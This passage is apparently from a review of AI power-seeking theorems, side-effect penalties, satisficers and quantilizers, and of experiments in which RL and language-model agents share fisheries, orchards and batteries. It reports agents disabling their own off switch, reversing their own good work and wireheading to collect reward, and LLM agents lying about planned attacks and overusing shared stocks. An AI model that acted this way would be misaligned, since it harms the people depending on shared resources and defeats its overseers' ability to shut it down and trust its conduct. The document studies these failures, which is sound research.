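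Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents accumulate resources if they value the future almost as much as the present. They also show that seeking power is not always optimal. In one small environment, moving to the state with more power (3/4, against 2/3 for the alternative) is the best move for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher whose results Thorstad discusses, gives an imaginary superintelligence random desires about the whole history of the world. Gallow finds that, for any complete plan that levels a forest and any that spares it, these desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The agent is more likely to pick plans that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later, but Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

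The preference for later choices could still lead an agent to take resources. Suppose an agent has ten plans, each equally likely to be its favourite, and nine of them begin by clearing a forest. It will probably clear the forest, although no single plan has an advantage over any other. If nine of the ten plans needed the forest standing, it would probably leave it alone. Gallow's result therefore shifts the dispute from what the agent desires to how much more it could do with the cleared land than with the forest. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, also cautions that an agent biased towards having more options is not necessarily trying to keep them safe, so it might risk its own survival or an ecosystem it depends on.

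### Tarsney's mixed result

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the earlier theorems depend on special assumptions, such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's separate regions, and so give only limited support to a claim about "a wide range of situations". In Tarsney's more general model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point the agent can still bring about a certain set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when this set is larger.

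Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected value and whose goal is random in a broad sense. No outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants, no goal is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything the alternative does and something extra. If the better position extends the set of available lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will accept some risk to get it. Money, energy and computing power might extend the set in this way, because they could help with any goal. Tarsney calls this link "a bit more tenuous", since it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that a resource helps with everything.

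The idealisation matters a lot for ecological destruction, because a machine that has wiped out an ecosystem can no longer bring about any outcome in which the ecosystem survives. If the list of outcomes distinguishes a living forest from a dead one, clearing the forest never offers everything that sparing it does, however much energy clearing provides, and the proofs just described would not apply. Tarsney's looser comparison allows outcomes to swap labels before the sets are compared. If clearing the land opens up a much wider range of lotteries in that sense, a random agent is more likely than not to clear it, but how much more likely depends on details of its goal.

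Many pairs of choices cannot be ranked. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two options. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent's goal | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
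| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An easily pleased machine might want little more than a secure electricity supply, while one that is hard to please might use up a continent's resources to improve its chances slightly.

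A machine's behaviour is easier to predict if it has a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would want such power unless their prospects were already excellent or getting it required very large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little in a crowded world where no one can get close to such power. Even if a machine had near-absolute power, how it would use it would remain uncertain, and it might either restore the Aral Sea or pave it over.

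### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes wanting resources from pursuing them to a catastrophic degree, and accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. Their proofs concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. A machine could do both without wanting to take anything from people, and it might equally want to stay switched on to save the whales. The proofs are just as far from showing that a machine would harm nature, because it could avoid shutdown without affecting a forest.

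Thorstad also objects to the theorems' reliance on counting states. In Turner and colleagues' model, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals because shutdown is a single state. Suppose designers replace it with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most goals. Either designers have found an easy way to retire dangerous machines, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same, in which case counting states was a poor guide to what the agent would do.

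The same problem arises with forests, because the theorem doesn't determine how a modeller should list the possible states. A modeller could count a living forest as one state and the factories that might replace it as thousands, and most shuffled goals would then favour clearing the forest. If the modeller instead counted every possible mixture of species in the forest as a separate state and "factory" as only one, most shuffled goals would favour keeping the forest.

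The objection I find in Thorstad's paper that reaches furthest is about the shuffling itself.

Thorstad argues that machines don't get their values at random from training, just as people don't get theirs at random from their upbringing. Most rearrangements of a kind person's values would make that person a criminal, because there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this doesn't mean that kind people only narrowly avoided becoming criminals. Similarly, a machine that learns about morality from reasonably good examples may be very unlikely to end up with one of the harmful rearrangements, however many there are. Turner and colleagues concede a related point, that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that this may be hard to do.

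Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also raises five challenges to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Their model is less exposed to the complaint about shuffling, because Theorem 2 involves no random goals. The theorem needs a capable maximiser, a compatible "cheap lunch" and a region whose condition does not affect the score. Even a well-trained machine might be indifferent to a particular marsh.

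## Side effects, and goals designed to limit them

A machine whose goals don't concern a marsh can destroy it even if it has no use for the marsh's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that takes resources on purpose, but an agent that digs a ditch beside the marsh to keep a road dry drains the marsh just as thoroughly.

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gives a general reason to expect damage of this kind. When a system optimises over several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Russell compares the result to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food.

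The word "often" matters because, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out, the claim isn't obviously true if the variables in the objective only need to take plausible values. A machine told to match last year's harvest could run the farm as people did then, and the river beside it would be no worse off. If it had to harvest as much as possible, it would have to do something new, and its objective doesn't include protecting the river.

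### The farm and the river

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn Russell's point into a theorem. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which people want more of. A person gives a robot an objective that counts only J of them, where J is less than L. The attributes compete for the same resources, which the model expresses as

C(s) ≤ 0

where s is the state of the world and C rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot changes the world step by step until its objective is as high as it can go.

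Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

Take a farm with a yield y and a river of quality r. Each further unit of either takes twice as much land, water and labour as the one before, and there are 20 units of resources:

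2^y + 2^r ≤ 20

People value yield (y) and river quality (r) equally, so the total value is y + r, but the robot counts only yield. A lifeless river has r = 0.

| Yield | River quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 4.31 | −3 | 1.31 |
| 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

The robot helps at first, because the fields had too few resources and the river had plenty. By the time the river is lifeless, the total is well below its starting value. The last two rows apply only if the river can become worse than lifeless, for example by carrying poison to a town downstream. Between the fourth row and the last, the robot gains 0.07 of yield while the river loses 10 units of quality.

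The second theorem, on how far value can fall, requires a condition called compactness. This roughly means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than any given level of value. The farm meets this condition because each extra unit of yield uses more resources than the last. Under this condition, if an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes total value below any given level, whichever attributes the objective counts and however the robot searches for improvements.

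In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem's condition can hold even when the robot does no harm overall. For example, if the river can't get worse than lifeless, a badly run farm that starts with a yield of 2 and a river quality of 2 ends with an overall value of 4.25, slightly better than before. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can be, although an incomplete objective could do harm even with such a limit.

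Neth proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance", which holds when some attribute outside the objective is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximising the objective ends up worse than doing nothing. People could reasonably disagree about whether the condition holds for one stream beside a very productive farm, but it is much harder to deny for the biosphere as a whole. All these results describe where the robot ends up, and Neth stresses that they don't indicate how soon it gets there.

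### Correcting the objective along the way

The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to make the robot hold everything outside its objective fixed, so that any gain in yield is a real gain. Keeping the river quality at 4 uses 16 of the farm's 20 units, so the yield cannot rise above 2. The rule protects the river but also blocks a change everyone would welcome, the move to the second row of the table. In practice, the robot would also have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

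Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep revising the objective. A person puts the attributes that currently matter most into the objective, lets the robot work for a short time, and then updates the list. Efficiency helps here, because a robot that might wreck the river for a trivial gain in yield has to be switched off at once. They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which lowers other attributes only as far as its objective requires. Each round then improves the world, provided the robot doesn't change it faster than people can react.

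Neth objects that the person would need to measure every attribute, but the objective was left incomplete because measuring them was difficult. A more modest policy is to stop the machine when things start to get worse. Neth warns that even this is difficult, because harm may appear late and may have other causes. A farmer who finds dead fish after a dry summer may not be able to tell whether the machine or the weather killed them.

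### Penalties and their baselines

Instead of listing everything worth protecting, a designer can penalise disturbance in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the machine's score at each step as

task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much that counts. With a suitable β, a robot will walk round a vase to avoid breaking it, but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

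Ecosystems change by themselves, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues compare three.

A penalty for side effects can use the world as the machine found it as the baseline. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Some agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. A machine looking after a valley might similarly stop a pond from silting up or a river from shifting its course.

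One baseline for measuring side effects is the world as it would be if the machine had never acted. This allows for natural change, but it can reward a machine for undoing its own good work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Several versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken without them. A machine that had saved a wood from fire would have the same incentive to burn it down afterwards.

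One baseline is the world as it would be if the machine did nothing at this one step. The machine takes everything it has done so far as given and compares acting now with pausing. Agents with this baseline behaved well in both tests. To catch delayed harm, they used a perfect model of their small world to forecast the two futures and compare them.

The stepwise baseline suits a changing ecosystem best, but it depends on a model of that ecosystem, and no such model is perfect. It also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. An agent driving that car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A machine running the pumps that keep mine waste out of a river would be in the same position. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*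 (2026) describes a baseline that might work better there, which Kosoy proposed for a related purpose. This baseline is what would happen if the machine always handed the decision to a person.

### Measuring lost options

The other choice is how to measure disturbance. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average loss in the machine's ability to reach each possible state:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(actual, x), 0)

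R measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the machine can get from one state to another. Suppose a valley has ten possible states, all fully reachable. Draining a pond makes one of them unreachable, so d is 0.1, while felling the forest makes six unreachable, so d is 0.6. If β is 10, the machine loses 1 point for draining the pond and 6 for felling the forest.

These figures depend on how someone lists the states. Thorstad made the same objection to counting states to predict what machines will pursue. A plain average also gives a future with a rare orchid the same weight as one with an extra car park. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps using human feedback, but then people have to say which parts of nature matter.

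Attainable utility preservation uses extra goals in place of states. The machine loses points for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R is the reward for the assigned task. Qᵢ is the reward the machine could collect for extra goal i after either taking action a or doing nothing in state s. λ sets the severity of the penalty.

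*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a game for testing such methods. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for tasks such as building grey patterns, and its reward is unaffected by what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents with and without the penalty, using a single extra goal that a program had generated from random exploration.

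| Task | Damage to green patterns, relative to the unpenalised agent | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |

One arbitrary goal helped a surprising amount. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve, so that almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. But the agents still caused damage in every task, and when the researchers made the penalty large enough, the agent stopped moving.

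They also tried penalising any difference from the starting picture. In two of the tasks without random new cells, this simpler rule protected the green patterns better than attainable utility preservation. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward. A machine in a living landscape would be in much the same situation, because the landscape also changes on its own.

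Both measures protect the machine's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out for attainable utility. If the loss of a frog species made none of the extra goals easier or harder, the machine would receive no penalty for causing it. A person could add the frogs' survival as one of the goals, but would have to think of it first.

Recent work has not removed the main obstacles. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures still work only in fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require the machine to observe the state of the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during use, and guarantees limits on how often violations occur. This helps if the system detects violations promptly, which is hard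 when the violation is a gradual loss of soil.

Penalties can also affect language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies AI agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. With a penalty for such damage, the harm rate among these risky favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate at which the agents did favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty applied to a harm specified in advance, so the result shows that agents respond to a known victim but has little bearing on harms that nobody listed.

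### Restoration and many small effects

Whether a penalty would block restoration depends partly on whether it treats new options as a disturbance. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in the machine's ability to achieve the extra goals, so a machine that brought beavers back to a valley would lose points if their ponds made some of those goals easier. Relative reachability, in the form above, penalises only the loss of options. But restoration often removes options too, since changes such as removing a dam or clearing an island of rats to save its seabirds are hard to undo.

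Penalising an agent only for reducing options discourages restoration less than penalising any change in options, but it can make the agent harder to turn off. Krakovna and colleagues ran a test in which an agent could disable its own off switch. With the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for reducing options disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone.

A designer could make restoration the machine's task and set the reward high enough to outweigh the penalty for side effects. A machine with some other task would still have no reason to repair a damaged valley, because leaving the valley unchanged would incur no penalty.

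Penalising each machine's side effects can also miss harm that many machines cause together. Suppose a river carries 1,000 cubic metres of water a second and a million machines each draw one litre a second. Together they take the whole river, yet when each machine compares the river with and without its own litre, the difference is usually too small to matter. Under the stepwise baseline, each machine also treats the water that the others have already taken as part of the background. A cap on total withdrawals, shared out among the machines, would prevent this, but a penalty on one machine's effects doesn't set such a cap.

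### Satisficers

The farm robot might do less damage if it were a satisficer that accepted any yield of at least 3. It could then stop at the second row of the table, where the river is in good condition.

It might not, though, because every later row also has a yield above 3 and the robot has no preference among them. If the first acceptable plan it finds involves dumping waste in the river, it will follow that plan. The threshold also has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds that exploration never settles down when the satisfaction level is too high. A yield of 5 would take 32 units of resources on a farm that has 20, so a robot with that threshold would keep looking for ways to reach it.

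Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises a deeper objection in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which is that building a maximiser is also a way of meeting the threshold. A very lazy person who could create hard-working genies might find that creating one takes the least effort. Similarly, a satisficing machine could build a maximising successor or rewrite itself as one.

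This shows only that a satisficer could build a maximiser. Planting wheat can also produce a yield of 3, and a machine that takes the first acceptable plan would probably find that one first. The designer could add a second threshold that a yield maximiser would break, such as a river quality of at least 3. But the designer would have to remember the river, because a satisficer is no better than a maximiser at protecting things left out of its goal.

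Yudkowsky also expects commercial pressure to discourage companies from building easygoing machines. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. This argument is about what companies will choose to build, so it doesn't show that satisficers are impossible. Laws or contracts could change companies' incentives.

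### Bounded goals

A bounded goal has a highest possible score, but a maximiser can still use more resources to become more certain of reaching it, as in Bostrom's example of the machine with 32 paperclips. Suppose a machine has a 99% chance of success, and each hectare of forest it clears divides its chance of failure by ten. The first hectare adds 0.9 percentage points to its chance of success, the second adds 0.09, and so on.

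Even so, the bound makes a big difference once there is a penalty for clearing forest. All the forest on Earth could add at most one percentage point to this machine's chance of success, so a penalty worth more than one point per hectare would protect every hectare, however efficient the machine became. For the chess robot, whose wins had no limit, a penalty that protected the forest at first stopped working when the robot improved. A bound limits how much a machine can gain from greater ability, so the penalty doesn't have to grow as the machine improves.

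The bound has to cover every part of the machine's goals. Yudkowsky expects training to produce goals with perhaps a hundred parts that nobody chose. If even one part has no effective limit, the machine still has a reason to take more energy. How serious this problem is depends on how well developers can control the goals a machine learns.

A bound also doesn't ensure that the machine reaches its target in the intended way. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests "homeostatic" rewards, which an agent earns by reducing a need, much as eating reduces hunger. The agent can never collect more relief than the need it started with. Across several tasks, learning agents still "wireheaded", meaning they got the satisfaction signal without doing the task it was supposed to track. A machine responsible for keeping a river clean might similarly tamper with the water sensor, which would use few resources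 but leave the river dirty.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that ordinary farmers might follow, ranks the plans by its objective, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No plan can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was to begin with:

chance of choosing a plan ≤ its base probability ÷ q

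Suppose 10 out of 1,000 ordinary farming plans would kill the river, and all 10 give very high yields. A maximiser might well choose one of them. A quantilizer with q set to 10% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so its chance of killing the river is 10%. The limit also helps keep a quantilizer from building a maximiser. If one ordinary plan in a million would do so, the quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan is at most one in 100,000.

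The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. Ordinary farming plans emptied the Aral Sea, and a quantilizer that imitated the more productive of them would be no safer. Small risks also add up. If a million farms each ran a 10% risk of killing a different stream, they would kill about 100,000 streams. Krakovna and colleagues note that a quantilizer helps to prevent side effects but cannot measure them.

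*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this kind of restraint. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser of an imperfect objective causes catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. With much less information, an agent can still improve on the present if its capabilities are limited enough. The paper limits capabilities by keeping the agent's choices close to those that would look best without any information from the objective. The limit is hard to choose, because a machine kept too close to ordinary behaviour adds little and one allowed too far from it becomes dangerous.

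Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also recommend stopping short of full maximisation, but they change the objective too. Their machine would "softly" maximise people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, which they cautiously suggest may be safer than maximising utility directly. It would have a reason to protect a river that people might want to drink from or fish in, but little reason to protect a species that no human goal depended on.

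### Caring how a thing is done

So far we have assumed that the machine judges its plans by their results, with some allowance for side effects. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, argues that most possible goals for AI systems concern process as well as outcomes. A chess player may want to win without cheating, and a farm machine may aim for a good harvest without polluting. This fits Thorstad's point about not robbing banks, but goals about process don't necessarily protect nature. For example, a machine might have the goal of ploughing in straight lines but no goal that stops it ploughing through a marsh.

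It matters more which concerns developers can instil. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* puts most weight on motives to reject certain kinds of action, and much less on the machine's goals for the distant future. Its author thinks this approach can tolerate more errors. If a machine will not discharge waste into a river, greater efficiency makes no difference, because a larger harvest cannot outweigh the rule. The machine might still drain the river or overheat it, unless its rules cover those actions too.

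Designers also have to decide whether the task or the restriction comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* contrasts two answers. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and have the agent reduce side effects as far as it can within a permitted loss of performance. On the farm, where the highest yield is 4.25 with a lifeless river, a permitted loss of 5% is enough to raise the river quality from 0 to about 1.85. The *Mother-Child Proposal* paper prefers to limit harm first and let the agent pursue its objective within that limit. With a minimum river quality of 3, the farm can still reach a yield of 3.58. The first method limits the loss of yield without setting a minimum river quality, while the second sets a minimum but requires someone to know what quality the fish need.

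## How AI agents have managed shared resources in experiments

A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can draw on and each can deplete, such as a river from which a million machines take water a litre at a time. Researchers have given AI agents simulated orchards, fisheries and batteries to share, to see whether the stock lasts.

### The largest catch that can last

Suppose five fishers share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, the fish still in the lake double, up to that limit:

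next month's stock = 2 × (stock − total catch), or 100 if that is smaller

If the lake is full at 100 tons and the five fishers take 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons double and refill the lake. They can repeat that catch every month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and they catch the last fish in the third month. Their total catch is then 160 tons, compared with 600 tons over a year at 10 tons each per month.

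Each fisher still has a reason to take too much. Once the group is catching 50 tons, taking one extra ton this month leaves it with two fewer tons next month. Someone fishing alone would refuse that trade unless a ton now was worth more than two tons later. But if five fishers split the loss equally, the one who takes the extra ton gains a ton now and loses only 0.4 tons next month.

### Learning to overharvest

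In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a game in which agents collect apples. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch with none left stays bare until the game resets. The agents started with random moves and learned by trial and error which actions earned more apples. An agent alone on a small map came close to the best possible sustainable harvest.

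Groups did much worse. For about the first 900 games, the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding and picking apples, and the stock crashed. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as when they had moved at random. Their reward was the same throughout, so their greater skill at harvesting was enough to cause the decline.

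After about 1,500 games, the apple stock began to recover because the agents fought, rather than because they had agreed to pick less. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps, and the agents learned to use it on their competitors. With fewer agents picking at once, the apples could grow back, and the total harvest eventually slightly exceeded its early level. Agents without the beam learned much less sustainable habits. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent drove the others out of a territory and harvested sustainably inside it.

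A lone agent can overharvest too, at least for a while. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. At first the agent rarely chopped, and there were usually ten trees. Its experience in that period was consistent with two goals, chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. As it improved, it cut down every tree.

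The agent never left its original environment, although Thorstad describes its behaviour as deforestation in novel environments. Its own chopping created the unfamiliar conditions. After a long time with very few trees, the agent learned to spare the last one to three, and both the forest and the agent's reward recovered. It could learn this only because a few trees always grew back. In a version without this guaranteed regrowth, the agent still drove the trees extinct, and the loss was permanent. Trial and error is therefore a poor way to protect a real species, because the first serious error may drive it extinct.

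### Language models as fishers

An agent built on a language model can read the rules before it acts, so it can learn the consequences of overfishing without destroying the stock. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps, using the lake described above. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of a model privately choose their catches, see what the others took, and then talk. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, at which point the fishery collapses. The researchers also ran two versions with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river.

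GPT-4o did best, but it kept the stock going for the full year in only 8 of its 15 runs. Most models never managed it, and several used up the stock in the first month. When asked on their own how much to harvest, models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

Among the four best models, agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the stock by 22% compared with agents that could. In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable catch.

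Adding a sentence to each agent's memory also extended survival by four months on average. The sentence stated that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the stock would shrink the next month. Piatti and colleagues based it on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also included the sustainable amount, so the agents may have benefited less from moral reasoning than from having the calculation done for them.

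Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

All these models are now far behind the best available. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran the fishery with eight newer models. The rules are harsher, because a fisher who can't cover seven tons a round from catch and savings starves and drops out for good. Five fishers need 35 tons a round, well below the 50 that a full lake can supply. In 72.5% of the 40 runs, the lake lasted 12 rounds with at least one fisher left. In 52.5%, it lasted and nobody starved. The table gives results for five of the models, with only five runs each.

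| Model | Lake lasted, with at least one fisher left | Lake lasted and nobody starved | Rounds in which the group overfished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The GPT-5.4 Mini agents took the 35 tons they needed and left the rest. The Mistral agents never overfished either, but on average fewer than two of the five remained at the end, so a healthy lake doesn't prove that the fishers managed it well.

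The extra rule makes these survival rates hard to compare with those from 2024, but a single agent now rarely takes more than the whole group's sustainable catch. In the original tests, GPT-4o agents did so in about 11% of their decisions, and agents running several other models did so in more than a third. In Rehm's runs, the rate never exceeded 1.1%. Groups of the newer models fail because their five agents' moderate catches add up to more than the sustainable total.

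Rehm also let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the ordinary lake, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Rehm then shrank the lake until it could supply only 28 tons a round, enough for four fishers. At least one agent starved in every run without laws and in 97.5% of runs with them.

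The agents often proposed one solution, removing a member, but rarely voted for it. Across all the ordinary runs with laws, they passed 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named an agent to be removed. Letting the models reason for longer raised the success rate in the shrunken lake to 27.5%, as did a starting reserve of 100 units. Every success with longer reasoning involved removing members, whereas all five agents survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs with the reserve.

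Agents' choices can change with the wording of the prompt, so these votes do not show fixed preferences. In a separate test of a single removal law under severe scarcity, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. Who writes the prompt may therefore matter as much as which model is used.

### Four households and a battery

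*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that, unlike GovSim's fishers, cannot talk to each other. Four copies of a model each run a household that needs 10 kWh of electricity a night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day. Together they are 11 kWh short, which they can draw from a shared reserve. If the reserve runs out, they have to use costly power from the grid.

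The reserve refills itself according to a standard equation for fish stocks:

refill = growth rate × stock × (1 − stock ÷ capacity)

The reserve refills fastest when half full, because it cannot grow when empty or full. The researchers varied only the growth rate. They told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned it that heavy use could reduce what the reserve could hold later. They did not ask it to preserve the reserve or tell it that the run would last 24 rounds.

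The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over each run. A value of 0 means it never fell below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models left the reserve in good condition when it could meet the whole demand, but drained it when it couldn't. At the slowest refill rate, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs, and the households then had to buy far more power from the grid.

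They could have avoided this with a small cut in use. They wanted 11 kWh a night from the reserve, which could regain 9.17 kWh, so the gap was less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, ignoring wear on the battery. A 5% gain in appliance efficiency would also have closed it. Each household would have needed about 9.5 kWh a night, leaving the four 9.1 kWh short, just within what the reserve could supply. Efficiency would have solved the problem here because the households, like the machine with a fixed order of parts, had a limited amount to do.

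Selfishness doesn't fully explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they would run it down about as far as the language models did. The models therefore behaved collectively as if they were impatient, but the researchers don't claim that impatience was the cause, because poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference to the other two models.

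### A biosphere that could not grow back

The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* know roughly how their resource behaves, but in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) deliberately misled their agents. Twenty agents running on gpt-5-mini each control some industry and an army, and can attack their neighbours to seize industry. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, as do armies too large for their owner's green industry to offset. If the biosphere reaches zero, everyone loses. The researchers told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere, when in fact it could only slow the damage.

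When agents could see their neighbours' holdings, an average of 22.6% of the biosphere was left at the end, compared with 3.5% when they couldn't, even though attacks nearly tripled. In later runs, agents could also announce whom they planned to attack. This cut the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%, but it also cut the average share of agents that survived a run from 65% to 35%. As in the apple game, the resource lasted longer while competitors were removing each other. Even without permission to lie, agents acted against 44% of their announcements.

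Telling agents how much of the biosphere remained could make them less careful. In runs that began with a large biosphere, uninformed agents preserved 73% of it and informed agents 57%. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that agents relaxed once they knew the stock was safe. They write in their abstract that this information reduced depletion, but in these runs the informed agents depleted more. With only five runs in each condition, neither conclusion is well supported.

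The agents held the false belief about regrowth in every run, so the experiment can't show how much harm that belief did. But it illustrates how agents that agree perfectly on a level of use can still exhaust a resource if they overestimate how fast it recovers.

### Runaway consumption

None of these agents behaved much like Bostrom's paperclip machine. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) looked for this behaviour directly. They gave two small, now outdated models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a set of simple 100-step tasks and ran each task ten times per model.

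In one task, a single agent harvested a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku took more than was best in the long run, but didn't exhaust the stock. GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one trial it cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20, although it could have taken 5 units at every step indefinitely.

The runaway behaviour appeared when the models had two things to manage. In one task they had to keep two levels close to a target of 100. GPT-4o mini managed this at first, but in one trial it began to raise the second level, and from step 31 it increased its consumption by five units at a time. By the end it was consuming 325 units in a step and the level was almost 11,000 above the target. In another task, with diminishing returns on each of two goods, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one good for about 90 steps.

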